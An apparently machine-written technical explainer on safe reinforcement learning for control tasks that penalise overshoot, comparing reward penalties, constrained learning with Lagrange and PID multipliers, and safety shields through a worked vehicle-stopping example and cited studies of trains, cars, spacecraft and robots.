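# Safety shields and constrained reinforcement learning for control tasks that penalise overshoot

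## The control task and its three kinds of safeguard

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, receives a number (the reward) after each action, and adjusts its behaviour to increase the total reward. Engineers have tried the method on trains, cars, spacecraft and walking robots, mostly in simulation. In many of these tasks, the agent earns more reward for going faster, but the machine must not pass a certain point or exceed a certain limit. An agent that maximises such a reward ends up braking as late as it can. A small error in the brakes, the sensors or the timing then makes it overshoot, which means passing the stopping point or exceeding the limit.

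Designers guard against overshoot in three main ways. They can subtract a penalty from the reward whenever overshoot occurs. They can use constrained reinforcement learning, which trains the agent under an explicit limit on overshoot. Or they can put a separate component, called a shield, between the agent and the machine to check every action and override dangerous ones. The methods differ in how much the designer must know about the machine beforehand and in how strong a guarantee they provide.

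### A vehicle and a line

The example used throughout is a vehicle at rest 100 m before a line. It can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² and brake at up to 5 m/s², and every 0.5 s the agent chooses an acceleration between full braking and full throttle. The vehicle should stop at the line as soon as possible and must not cross it.

The standard way to describe such a problem formally is as a Markov decision process, which *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) writes as a tuple (S, A, T, r, γ). S is the set of states, each of which is here a pair of numbers, the distance x from the start and the speed v. A is the set of actions, here any acceleration u from −5 to 2 m/s². The transition function T gives the probability of each next state for a given state and action. The example is deterministic, and after one step the speed is v + 0.5u and the position is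 x + 0.5v + 0.125u, unless the vehicle comes to rest within the step. The reward r can be as simple as −0.5 per step, so that the total over a run is minus the travel time in seconds. The discount factor γ, a number just below 1, makes later rewards count slightly less than earlier ones.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Position and speed satisfy this if the brakes always behave the same way. If the brakes weakened as they heated up, the state would also have to include their temperature.

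A policy, usually written π(a|s), is the rule by which the agent picks an action in each state. In current work it is nearly always a neural network. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in Communications of the ACM, explains that the agent learns its policy over many episodes. An episode is one run from a starting state to an event that ends it. In the car-and-pedestrian task of *Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019), an episode ends when the car is inside a "safe box" around the crossing point while the pedestrian crosses, which counts as an accident; when the car passes before the pedestrian sets out; when the pedestrian finishes crossing; or when the car stops. For the vehicle and the line, an episode ends when the vehicle stops at the line, when it stops beyond the line, or when a time limit expires.

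Safe reinforcement learning adds a second signal, the cost, which records violations separately from the task score. If the cost is 1 on the step in which the vehicle crosses the line and 0 on every other step, its expected undiscounted total per episode is the share of runs that overshoot.

### The fastest run has no margin

The fastest run can be calculated by ignoring the half-second step and letting the acceleration change at any moment. After x metres, the vehicle can be moving no faster than full acceleration from rest allows, which is √(2·2·x), or √(4x). To stop within the remaining distance, it can also be moving no faster than √(2·5·(100 − x)), or √(10(100 − x)). Travel time is the integral of dx/v over the 100 m, so the fastest run keeps to the lower of these two limits at every point. The vehicle therefore accelerates fully until the limits are equal, then brakes fully. They are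 equal when 4x = 10(100 − x), which gives x = 71.4 m and a speed of √285.7, or 16.9 m/s. Accelerating takes 8.45 s and braking over the remaining 28.6 m takes 3.38 s, so the vehicle arrives after 11.8 s.

Once braking begins on this run, only full braking can keep the vehicle from crossing the line. If the brakes deliver 4 m/s² instead of the 5 m/s² the agent assumed, the squared speed falls from 285.7 to 285.7 − 2·4·28.6, or about 57.1, over the 28.6 m to the line. The vehicle crosses at 7.6 m/s and needs another 57.1/(2·4) = 7.1 m to stop. Braking late is worse. If the brakes work as assumed but the vehicle accelerates for one control step too long, it crosses at 11.0 m/s.

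Leaving a margin would have added only about 0.4 s to the fastest run. A run planned for brakes of 4 m/s² peaks at 16.3 m/s, starts braking 33.3 m before the line and arrives after 12.2 s. But a reward that counts only time encourages the agent to save that 0.4 s, and in a simulator whose brakes always deliver 5 m/s², the agent never experiences the weaker braking that would make the faster run overshoot.

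### Trains, cars, spacecraft and robots

The closest published match to the example is a train-control task in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). The train starts 1,000 m from a station at 30 m/s and should stop in the last 100 m before it. Once a second, the agent chooses between accelerating and braking, both at 4 m/s², and an incline of unknown shape adds to or subtracts from this acceleration. The reward is +10 for success, −10 for running past the station and −0.05 for every other step, which gives the agent a reason to hurry. Even though the reward penalised overshoot from the beginning, the train without a shield overshot about 111 times in 80,000 training steps, and still about once in 10,000 steps of testing (averages over three training runs).

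Emergency braking in cars is a similar task, with a moving obstacle in place of the line. *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (2020) describes the narrow margin these systems have between braking early to avoid an accident and braking late to conserve performance.

In spacecraft docking, the speed on arrival matters most. Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022), in *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, start a spacecraft at rest between 100 and 150 m from its target. It docks if it comes within 20 m at less than 0.2 m/s, and entering that region any faster counts as a crash. A speed limit that tightens as the craft approaches is meant to keep it controllable. The limit is 0.2 m/s plus about 0.002 m/s for each metre of distance, or about 0.41 m/s at 100 m. The vehicle in the running example has a similar limit, but it grows with the square root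 of the distance left.

The benchmark tasks for walking robots leave out the line and keep only a speed limit. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rewards simulated robots for moving faster and charges a cost related to their speed. *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty* (2025) sets the threshold at half the top speed that an ordinary agent reaches after a million training steps, so that the limit conflicts with the reward. In *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (2026), each step above the threshold costs 1, and the robot is allowed a total cost of 25 per episode. These limits are conventions for comparing algorithms. A simulated robot that breaks one only incurs the cost, and results on such tasks need some care when applied to trains.

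### Other meanings of overshoot

Control engineers use "overshoot" for something milder. When a controller receives a new target, the output may rise past it before settling. For example, a room keeps warming for a while after the thermostat switches the heater off, because the heater is still hot. Engineers measure this overshoot as a percentage of the step change in the target, and often accept some of it in exchange for a faster response. The output then returns to the target, whereas a train that has run past a signal has already done the damage, even if it reverses afterwards.

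The literature on constrained learning also uses "overshoot" to describe the training process rather than a vehicle's motion. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses "cost overshoot" to mean that the policy's expected cost rises above its limit during training. In one of the paper's runs, with a cost limit of 200, the cost swung back and forth throughout. If the designer tolerates one crossing in a hundred runs, the expected cost can stay below its limit throughout training even though the vehicle occasionally crosses the line. From here on, "overshoot" without qualification means passing a physical point or limit.

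### Penalties, constrained learning and shields

A penalty is a negative amount that the designer adds to the reward when overshoot occurs. It is popular because it needs no new algorithm and no model of the brakes. *How to ensure a safe control strategy?* (2023), a study of urban rail, tabulates how earlier learning agents for trains avoided overspeed, and finds that most either penalised it or set the speed equal to the limit. It objects to both. Capping the speed takes the choice of action away from the agent and may lower its long-term reward. The effect of a penalty depends on its weight, and the designer must run several simulations to learn what a given weight does. The weight in effect sets how many seconds one overshoot is worth, a figure that few railway operators could readily give.

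Constrained learning keeps reward and cost separate, and the designer sets a limit d on expected cost instead of a penalty weight. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward J(π) among those whose expected cost J_C(π) is at most d. For the vehicle, d = 0.01 would mean at most one overshoot in a hundred runs on average, a limit that an operator or a regulator can at least debate. The usual algorithm still applies a penalty, but adjusts its weight, a Lagrange multiplier, during training. As with a fixed penalty, the agent learns which actions are dangerous by taking them, so it will overshoot often early in training.

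A shield prevents unsafe actions even before the agent has learned to avoid them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the idea in two versions. One gives the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, and the other lets it choose and corrects the action if necessary. For example, after 8 s of full acceleration, the vehicle is at 64 m and travelling at 16 m/s. Another half-second of full acceleration would bring it to 72.25 m at 17 m/s. Full braking from there takes 28.9 m, but only 27.75 m would remain. If the agent proposes this, a correcting shield calculates the result, rejects the proposal and applies a fallback action, here the brakes. It keeps the vehicle inside the safe set, the states from which some sequence of available actions avoids overshoot for ever. Other authors call the same device a safety filter or, like Hamilton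 and colleagues, run time assurance. Railways use something very similar in ordinary service. According to *Braking curves*, a page of the European Union Agency for Railways (ERA), the European Train Control System predicts how the train's speed will fall, monitors position and speed against their limits, and commands the brakes if the train would otherwise exceed them.

### Soft, probabilistic and hard guarantees

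*Safe Learning in Robotics* (Brunke, Greeff and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes three levels of protection. If the condition is x ≤ 100 at every time step, a hard guarantee means that it always holds, and a probabilistic guarantee means that it holds at each step with at least a stated probability p. At the soft level, the method only encourages the condition, for instance by permitting x ≤ 100 + ε and penalising ε in the objective.

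The three kinds of safeguard do not match the three levels of guarantee one-to-one. Penalties are soft, and so is constrained learning in its usual form, because its limit applies to an average. A robot with a cost limit of 25 per episode can meet it by speeding for 25 steps in every episode, or for 250 steps in one episode out of ten. *Enforcing Hard Constraints with Soft Barriers* (2022) points out that meeting a limit on expected cost does not imply any probability of safety from a given starting state. This is true even of the vehicle's all-or-nothing cost, where the expected cost is the overshoot rate, because that rate is averaged over all starting states. If one episode in a hundred began with the vehicle already moving and close to the line, a policy that overshot in all of those episodes and no others would satisfy d = 0.01.

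Probabilistic guarantees also need careful reading, because a probability per step can differ greatly from a probability per run. For the line, the two agree if the vehicle never reverses, because a vehicle that crosses the line stays across it, and its position at the last step shows whether it ever crossed. For a speed limit they can differ, since a robot that keeps to the limit with probability 0.99 at each of 100 steps may still break it once in every run.

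Shields can reach either of the upper two levels. When the train's braking power is known, Feng and colleagues can prove that a shielded train never passes its stopping point if it starts with enough room to brake. Their proof uses a logic made for systems that mix digital control with continuous motion. When the shield has to estimate an unknown slope from noisy measurements, they can prove only that the whole run stays safe with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is a limit on risk that the designer sets in advance.

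According to Krasowski and colleagues, even a hard guarantee holds only if the model covers everything relevant to safety in the real system, including its uncertainties. They consider provably safe methods inapplicable where no such model exists. In the running example, a shield that assumes the brakes can deliver 5 m/s² will let the vehicle enter states from which it can stop in time only by braking at 5 m/s². If the true figure is 4 m/s², the vehicle will cross the line even with the shield switched on.

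The guarantee also covers only the constraint as written. In the docking task of Hamilton and colleagues, a spacecraft could obey the speed limit and still fail, because the limit at 20 m from the target is 0.24 m/s and their scoring treats anything above 0.2 m/s at that distance as a crash.

Whether a task needs a hard guarantee depends on the consequences of a single overshoot. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) reserves hard methods for cases where one violation is catastrophic, such as a collision. It considers soft methods adequate in simulation or where the system can recover, for example from going slightly too fast. Hard methods require accurate models and make the system behave more cautiously. The review recommends combining the two, with soft reward shaping during training and a hard filter on actions in deployment.

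## Choosing the reward for speed and the penalty for overshoot

A designer who relies on a penalty must decide how to reward speed, how the penalty should depend on the overshoot, whether a run ends when the vehicle crosses the line, and how heavily to discount later rewards. These choices interact, so a penalty of 100 points can be strict in one task and lenient in another.

### Reward per second or per metre

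The running example subtracts 0.5 points per half-second step, so saving a second anywhere in the run gains the agent one point. The main alternative is to reward distance, for example with one point per metre. A reward equal to the current speed amounts to the same thing, since speed multiplied by the duration of a step is the distance covered.

The reward per metre has to stop at the line, or the vehicle will earn more by driving past it. Every run that stops at the line then earns the same 100 points however long it takes, so only the discount factor gives the vehicle a reason to hurry. With γ = 0.99 per half-second step, a one-second delay lowers the value of all later rewards by about 2%. The loss is about 2 points at the start, when 100 m remain, but only 0.2 points when 10 m remain.

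A penalty per second can instead lead the agent to end the run early, even badly, because it then loses fewer points. *ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a chain of four states in which each step loses 1 point and the unsafe state is nearer than the goal. If entering the unsafe state loses no more points than any other step, the best policy goes straight there. A penalty of more than 2 points for entering it makes the goal the better choice, as long as the agent's actions always work. If the last step towards the goal often fails, this penalty has to be larger, because the agent would otherwise enter the unsafe state to avoid losing points on further attempts.

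### Fixed and graded penalties

The simplest penalty is a fixed amount. *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases* (2025), for example, suggests a large negative reward, such as −3,000, for a collision. But once the vehicle can no longer stop in time, a fixed penalty gives the agent no reason to brake. Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a penalty term that grows with the square of the impact speed.

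The penalty can also grow with the distance past the line. A vehicle that crosses at speed v and brakes at 5 m/s² travels another v²/10 metres, so with constant braking this penalty differs from one based on squared speed only by a constant factor. The two penalties rank outcomes differently when braking varies. A vehicle that crosses at 7.6 m/s stops after 5.7 m if it brakes at 5 m/s² and after 7.1 m if it brakes at 4 m/s², but only the distance penalty is larger in the second case. Squared speed is the natural choice for collisions because it is proportional to impact energy, while distance is more suitable when an overshoot could obstruct other traffic, as when a train blocks a junction.

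Racing agents use both forms. *Expert Human-Level Driving in Gran Turismo Sport Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) penalises wall contact in proportion to the square of the speed, to keep the agent from saving time by hitting walls. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) penalises time spent off the track multiplied by speed, which is roughly the distance driven there.

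A graded penalty with no fixed part is too small to deter slow crossings. Suppose the run ends at the line and the penalty for crossing at speed v is kv² points. A vehicle that plans to cross at v skips the last v/5 seconds of braking, which saves about 0.2v points. For any k, this saving is larger than the penalty when v is small enough. With k = 0.01, the weight that Chae and colleagues used, the best plan in the running example is to cross at 6.3 m/s, for a net gain of 0.63 points. Raising k to 1 lowers the best crossing speed to 0.1 m/s, but not to zero. A fixed part of more than 0.63 points would remove the incentive to cross in either case.

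### Whether the run ends at the line

That calculation depends on the run ending at the line. If time is counted until the vehicle stops, as in the running example, a planned overshoot saves no time, because the vehicle reaches a higher speed and takes longer to stop. With a per-second penalty, it is therefore safer to end the run only when the vehicle stops.

Positive rewards have the opposite effect, because an agent whose episode ends early loses all the reward it would have earned later. Some walking-robot tasks give a constant "alive bonus" for each step on which the robot stays upright. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) removed this bonus from their tests because it builds the safety objective into the task reward.

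### The discount factor

The agent receives the penalty some time after the decision that made overshoot unavoidable, so discounting shrinks it. A vehicle that begins braking slightly too late from 16.9 m/s crosses the line about 3.4 s, or 7 steps, later. At γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 still counts as 93 at the moment of the decision.

With the same γ, shorter steps shrink a delayed penalty much more. Kumar, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning-based longitudinal control strategy for automated vehicles at signalised intersections*, also use γ = 0.99, but their agent acts every 0.04 s. Their car needs 3.75 s, or 94 steps, to stop from 15 m/s, over which a penalty of 100 shrinks to 39. To discount at the same rate per second as the running example, they would need a γ of about 0.9992. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Neural Network Guidance for Lane-Free Autonomous Driving*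 (2026) shrinks the penalty even faster, dividing it by the number of steps until the predicted collision, on the grounds that a collision far ahead is less likely to happen.

Thomas and colleagues worked out how large a penalty has to be. They assume that any state from which a violation is unavoidable leads to one within H steps, and that after a violation the agent pays c points at every step for ever. At best, an unsafe action earns the maximum reward r_max for H steps and then −c for ever. At worst, a safe action earns the minimum reward r_min for ever. The safe action is always better if

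c > (r_max − r_min)/γ^H − r_max.

In the running example, r_min is −0.5, r_max is 0 and H is 7, so c must exceed 0.54 points per step. This is equivalent to a single penalty of 0.54/(1 − 0.99), or about 54 points. *Safe Value Functions* (2021) similarly proves that any large enough penalty makes the optimal controllers safe. But the required size depends on the safe set, which designers rarely know accurately.

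Thomas and colleagues' formula also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same effect. If the brakes vary from run to run, braking later usually increases the risk of overshoot, and the size of the penalty determines how much risk is worth taking.

### The break-even probability

Suppose braking later gains g points but raises the probability of overshoot by Δp, and the penalty for an overshoot is C points. The expected total changes by g − Δp·C, so the agent gains by braking later as long as Δp is below g/C. If braking later saves half a second, each second saved earns one point, and C = 100, the break-even Δp is 0.5/100, or 0.5%. The agent then gains by braking later if this adds fewer than one overshoot per 200 runs.

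C has to include everything the agent loses by overshooting. In the train task of Feng and colleagues, success earned +10 points and overshoot earned −10, a difference of 20 points. Saving a second was worth 0.05 points, so it justified increasing the risk of overshoot by up to 0.25 percentage points.

In the running example, leaving enough margin to stop with brakes as weak as 4 m/s² adds about 0.4 s to a run. With an overshoot penalty of C = 100, the agent gets a higher expected return without that margin if the brakes are that weak in fewer than 0.4% of runs.

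The agent keeps braking later until the next delay would add more than g/C to the probability of overshoot. The ratio therefore limits the risk added by each further delay, not the overall overshoot rate. That rate also depends on how the brakes vary, so a designer can't work it out from the penalty alone.

If a run may last at most 60 s, a parked vehicle scores −60, a good run scores about −12, and an overshoot subtracts a further C. By the same arithmetic, driving scores better on average than staying parked only while the overshoot rate is below 48/C.

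| Penalty C | Braking 0.5 s later pays if it adds less than | Parking pays if the overshoot rate is above | Runs per added overshoot at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5% | never | 20 |
| 100 | 0.5% | 48% | 200 |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 4.8% | 2,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 0.48% | 20,000 |

Raising the overshoot penalty C makes the trained agent more careful, but it also makes learning harder. Overshoots teach the agent where to brake, and as they become rarer, it needs more runs to detect a difference in risk. A high penalty can also discourage the agent from moving early in training, when it overshoots often. With C = 1,000, an agent that still overshoots in 10% of runs scores better by staying parked, which gives it no practice at braking. In a milder form of this problem, the agent stops far short of the line and then creeps forward or stays there.

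Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured this trade-off in a small grid world with a lava square, where a random action replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. They varied the penalty for entering the lava from 0 to 5 points and found that larger penalties reduced failures but slowed learning. They also give a formula for the smallest penalty that makes the best policy as safe as possible: the range of rewards per step, multiplied by the longest expected run in steps, divided by the "controllability" of the task. Controllability is 1 if the agent's actions fully determine the outcome and falls towards 0 as the outcome depends more on chance. With predictable brakes, the running example needs a penalty of 0.5 × 120 = 60 points, which equals the total time penalty for the longest possible run. The required penalty grows without limit as the brakes become less predictable.

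Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, discuss the objection that a large collision penalty can teach an agent to stay parked. They suggest starting from a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the agent improves. Constrained learning adjusts the penalty's weight automatically.

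### Braking rewards from 2017 to 2020

Chae and colleagues' system is now mainly of historical interest, but its reward is unusually well documented. A car approaches a pedestrian who may step into the road, and every 0.1 s the agent chooses either no braking or one of three braking levels up to 9.8 m/s². Coming within 3 m of the crossing pedestrian counts as a collision.

The reward contains no term for time. It discourages early braking instead. For each m/s of speed it sheds, the agent loses 0.1 points plus 0.001 times the squared distance to the pedestrian in metres. In a collision, it loses 100 points plus 0.01 times the squared speed. The speed term is supposed to make the car slow down even when it can't avoid the collision, but at 16.7 m/s, the highest starting speed, it adds only 2.8 points. Below 5 m/s, slowing further adds more to the braking penalty than it takes off the collision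 penalty.

With these weights, full braking from 16.7 m/s lowers the total reward by about 29 points if it begins 50 m from the pedestrian and by about 4 points if it begins at 20 m. Without discounting, waiting until 20 m gives a higher expected reward unless it raises the probability of a collision by more than about 25 percentage points.

The test results were nevertheless good. Chae and colleagues ran 10,000 trials at each of 16 values of the time to collision when the pedestrian set out. The collision rate was zero at 1.5 s or more, 0.74% at 1.3 s, 18.85% at 1.1 s and 61.29% at 0.9 s. They judged that even full braking could not have prevented these collisions. The tests varied the starting speed and the pedestrian but not the brakes, so waiting until about 20 m added almost no risk, and the lenient reward caused no visible harm. In a car with unreliable brakes, the same reward could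 produce a much more dangerous agent.

*Multi-Objective Autonomous Braking System using Naturalistic Dataset* (2019) set a collision penalty of 0.1 points per m/s of speed. It also subtracted 0.01 points per m/s at every step, to stop the agent from taking the risk of trying to pass before the pedestrian set out, and penalised jerky braking. At the starting speed of 11.1 m/s, the collision penalty was 1.1 points, the same as the speed penalty for ten steps at that speed. The agent had no accidents in 464 test trials. But the trials were a weak test of the collision penalty, because the reward gave the agent no incentive to maintain speed and the car always had ample time to stop.

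*Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (2020) built on the 2017 reward and let the agent set brake and throttle continuously. In one scenario, a car approaches a stationary obstacle 60 m away at 8 to 28 m/s. The penalty for a collision is at least 50 points, plus 0.01 times the squared speed and a small term that depends on the last action. The penalty for stopping too early is 15 points plus 0.01 times the squared distance, so a car that stops 55 m from the obstacle loses about 45 points, nearly as much as in a slow collision. The agent gains 0.5 points for each step without a collision or early stop. This rewards it for avoiding both but not for arriving sooner, since a slower approach takes more steps and so gains more points. A second scenario, with two cars at an intersection, adds a penalty of at least 30 points for crossing too fast. The paper reports reward curves over 2,000 training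 episodes and describes one test run, but gives no collision rate.

### A 2025 controller for traffic lights

Kumar and colleagues' controller drives a car towards a traffic light, sometimes behind another car. When the light is red, or amber with enough room to stop, the simulator places a virtual stationary car at the stop line, so stopping there becomes ordinary car-following. If the light turns amber when the car is too close to stop comfortably, braking incurs a penalty.

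At each step, the agent can earn up to 1.5 points for keeping the desired gap, which is 2 m plus 1.5 s of travel at the current speed. It loses up to 1.5 points if it would hit the car ahead within 4 s at current speeds. Further terms penalise strong acceleration or braking, jerk, and speeds above 15 m/s. A collision costs 50 points and ends the episode. The authors chose this figure after trying several weights. (Their printed formula multiplies the −50 by a further weight of 50, which would make it −2,500, but the text gives −50.)

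The 50-point collision penalty equals only about 1.3 s of perfect car-following, which earns 1.5 points per step, or 37.5 points per second at 25 steps per second. Most of the deterrent comes from ending the episode, because the agent loses all future reward. With γ = 0.99, an endless stream of 1.5 points per step has a discounted value of 150 points.

Two agents, each using a different learning algorithm, trained on 95 recorded and 200 simulated trajectories of the car ahead. Neither collided on the 63 recorded trajectories kept for testing or ran a red light in 128 simulated signal scenarios. Both also stopped in time when the car ahead braked at 6 m/s², although their own braking was limited to 4 m/s². The system included a rule that applied full braking whenever the gap fell below a calculated safe distance, whatever the agent had chosen, so these results cannot be credited to the reward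 alone. The samples are also small. Zero violations in 128 random trials would still be compatible with a true violation rate of about 2%.

### Accident rates implied by published rewards

Knox and colleagues calculated how many collisions a reward tolerates, whatever the agent trained on it actually does. They reviewed 19 papers on learned driving and examined 10 in detail. For each reward, they estimated the total for a successful trip, for a trip that ends in a crash halfway, and for a car that stays parked. They then looked for the success probability p at which driving and parking score the same:

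G(parked) = p·G(success) + (1 − p)·G(crash).

In one task, a car has to cross an intersection. The total reward was 0.8 for success, −10.1 for a crash and −1 for staying put. Driving and staying put therefore have the same expected reward when the probability of success is p = 0.835, or about five successful trips per crash. Since each trip covers only 20 m, driving has the higher expected reward as long as the car averages more than about 0.11 km between crashes.

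Nine of the ten rewards allowed the calculation. In seven of them, crashing halfway scored higher than staying parked, so no crash rate would have made parking the better choice. Under the strictest of the nine, driving and parking scored equally at about one collision per kilometre. By a rough estimate, drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 crash about 2,000 times less often than that.

One of the nine tasks was a racing game, to which road standards do not apply, and the figures depend on assumed speeds and trip lengths. The calculation also covers only the reward, and the trained agent may drive far more safely than its reward requires, as the 2017 braking agent did. But the calculation does show that these rewards could not have been used to distinguish an acceptable driver from a terrible one.

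Some recent papers use weights that are no stricter. *Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives 100 points for arriving and −50 for a collision. Counting only these two terms, setting out is worthwhile unless the car crashes on more than two thirds of its trips. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting a vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. On the same basis, the break-even crash rate is 71% if all crashes are with vehicles and 62.5% if all are with pedestrians or cyclists.

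*A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that no existing standard defines safety in a form that designers could turn into a reward. All eight research teams that described their process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the agent behaved well. A reward tuned in one setting may not work as well in another. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), two simplified versions of a risk-aware reward had collision rates of 35.5% and 42.5% at a traffic density of 0.5. At a density of 1.0, their rates were nearly equal, at 62.7% and 61.9%, while the full version had a rate of 38.8%.

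A more systematic check is to ask people which of two runs is better and see whether the reward ranks them the same way. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) turned this agreement into a score and tested it with 11 people. Those who had the score chose better rewards and found the work less demanding. In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026), participants used the score while writing rewards themselves. The score helped, but they still went through 40 versions.

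### Symptoms of a badly set penalty

A designer should plot the overshoot rate, the arrival rate and the travel time separately, because the total reward can hide a problem. With C = 10, for example, an overshoot rate of 5% lowers the average total by only 0.5 points, the same as driving half a second slower. For the vehicle and the line, the main warning signs are these:

- The total keeps improving while the overshoot rate levels off above what the operator accepts. The penalty is too small.
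- The total settles near −60 with no overshoots and no arrivals. The agent has learned to stay parked, usually because the penalty was too large for a beginner.
- The vehicle stops well short of the line or creeps towards it. The penalty may be too large, or the reward may offer too little for the last few metres.
- Runs become shorter but arrivals do not increase. The agent may be crossing the line to escape the charge for time.
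- The vehicle regularly crosses at walking pace, which suggests a graded penalty with no fixed part. If it doesn't brake at all once overshoot is unavoidable, the penalty is probably fixed.
- The total swings up and down without settling. Overshoots may be too rare for steady learning. Chae and colleagues had this problem until they stored collisions in a separate "trauma memory" and included ten steps from it in every training batch. Training then settled after about 2,000 episodes.

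Some of these symptoms can also appear when the learning algorithm has not yet found the best policy. To tell the difference, Knox and colleagues recommend calculating the total reward for a bad run and for the same run with only the fault corrected. If the bad run scores higher, the reward function is wrong, and further training will reinforce the behaviour.

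## Training under a limit on overshoot

In constrained learning, the designer sets a limit on overshoot instead of a penalty weight, and the training algorithm has to meet it.

### The constrained problem

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary one with two additions, a cost function c and a limit d. If J(π) is the expected total reward of policy π and J_C(π) is its expected total cost, the problem is to

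maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

Many papers discount the cost as they do the reward, which loosens the limit in a stopping task. The vehicle in the running example reaches the line after about 24 steps, so at γ = 0.99 a crossing counts as only 0.79. A limit of 0.01 would allow it to overshoot in 1.27% of runs rather than 1%. Stooke and colleagues avoid this by using the undiscounted total cost for each episode, as do the examples below.

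### From a limit to a penalty weight

The standard way to solve the problem is to combine reward and cost into one quantity, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

Suppose an opponent sees the policy and then chooses the multiplier λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy exceeds the limit, the opponent can make L as negative as they like by choosing a large enough λ. If the policy respects the limit, they can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J(π). The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the one with the highest J(π) within the limit.

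In practice, the algorithm alternates between the two choices. With λ fixed, λd is a constant, so improving the policy is ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty of λ points per unit of cost. With the policy fixed, L changes by −(J_C − d) for each unit of λ. A downhill step of size η gives the update

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J − d)),

where J is the cost measured in recent runs.

For example, suppose that the vehicle's brakes vary, that it overshoots in half of all runs if it leaves no margin, and that each 0.1 s of margin divides this rate by e (about 2.7). With a margin of m seconds, the vehicle loses m points for time and an expected 0.5λ·e^(−m/0.1) points in penalties, where λ is the multiplier. The total loss is smallest when the overshoot rate is 0.1/λ. A limit of d = 0.01 therefore requires the multiplier to settle at 10 points per overshoot, which corresponds to a margin of 0.39 s.

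The algorithm isn't given this information and starts at λ = 0. Let η be 20, and suppose the policy's overshoot rate can fall by at most half between updates.

| Update | Measured overshoot rate | Change in λ | λ after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | +9.8 | 9.8 |
| 2 | 25% | +4.8 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 12.5% | +2.3 | 16.9 |
| 4 | 6.25% | +1.05 | 17.95 |
| 5 | 3.1% | +0.43 | 18.4 |
| 6 | 1.6% | +0.11 | 18.5 |
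| 7 | 0.8% | −0.04 | 18.4 |

After one update, the multiplier λ is almost exactly right. It keeps rising because the policy has not yet adapted, and it peaks at nearly twice the value needed. λ then falls slowly. Even if the vehicle stopped overshooting altogether, λ would fall by only ηd = 0.2 per update and would take 37 updates to reach 11. If the policy instead adapts to each new value of λ and overshoots at the rate 0.1/λ, reaching 11 takes about 140 updates.

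### Why the multiplier oscillates

The multiplier λ is a running total of past violations, so it is highest when the cost drops back to the limit. The policy then becomes more cautious than necessary. If the policy also reacts late as λ falls, the overshoot rate is still below 1% when λ passes 10, so λ keeps falling until the vehicle overshoots too often again.

Stooke and colleagues describe this in the language of control engineering. A controller that reacts only to the accumulated error is an integral controller, and a badly tuned one swings back and forth, with its output a quarter of a cycle behind the error. They also give the equation of motion. If x stands for the policy's parameters, f(x) for the quantity to minimise and g(x) for the excess cost, then continuous updates of x and λ follow

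ẍ + Aẋ + αg(x)∇g = 0,

where α is the multiplier's learning rate and A is built from the curvatures of f and g. This is the equation of a spring with friction. The excess cost supplies the force and A the friction, and with too little friction the system swings.

Measurement noise adds to the problem. If the vehicle's true overshoot rate is exactly 1% and each update uses 100 runs, 37% of the batches contain no overshoot and 26% contain two or more. The multiplier then moves even though the policy has not changed.

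A constraint can also make the best policy switch abruptly. Suppose the brakes deliver 4 m/s² in 5% of runs and 5 m/s² in the rest, and the vehicle can plan for either figure. Planning for the weaker brakes takes 0.4 s longer but removes a 5% risk of overshoot, so it is the better choice when λ is above about 8. As λ rises past that value, the overshoot rate drops from 5% to zero. Under a 1% limit, the policy with the shortest average time plans for the stronger brakes in one run out of five, chosen at random, but this would be hard to justify to a railway inspector.

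### Damping with proportional and derivative terms

Stooke and colleagues' remedy is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard device in industry. At each update it computes

Δ = J − d,
I ← max(0, I + Δ),
λ = max(0, K_P·Δ + K_I·I + K_D·max(0, J − J_prev)),

where J_prev is the previous measured cost and the designer chooses the three gains K. With K_P and K_D at zero, this is the ordinary Lagrangian method.

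The proportional term is proportional to the current violation and disappears with it. With K_P = 20, it adds 9.8 points when the vehicle overshoots in 50% of runs, 0.4 points at 3%, and nothing at 1%. It acts as friction in the equation above. The derivative term responds to rising cost even below the limit. If the overshoot rate climbs from 0.4% to 0.8%, the integral term is still shrinking, but a derivative gain of 500 adds 2 points.

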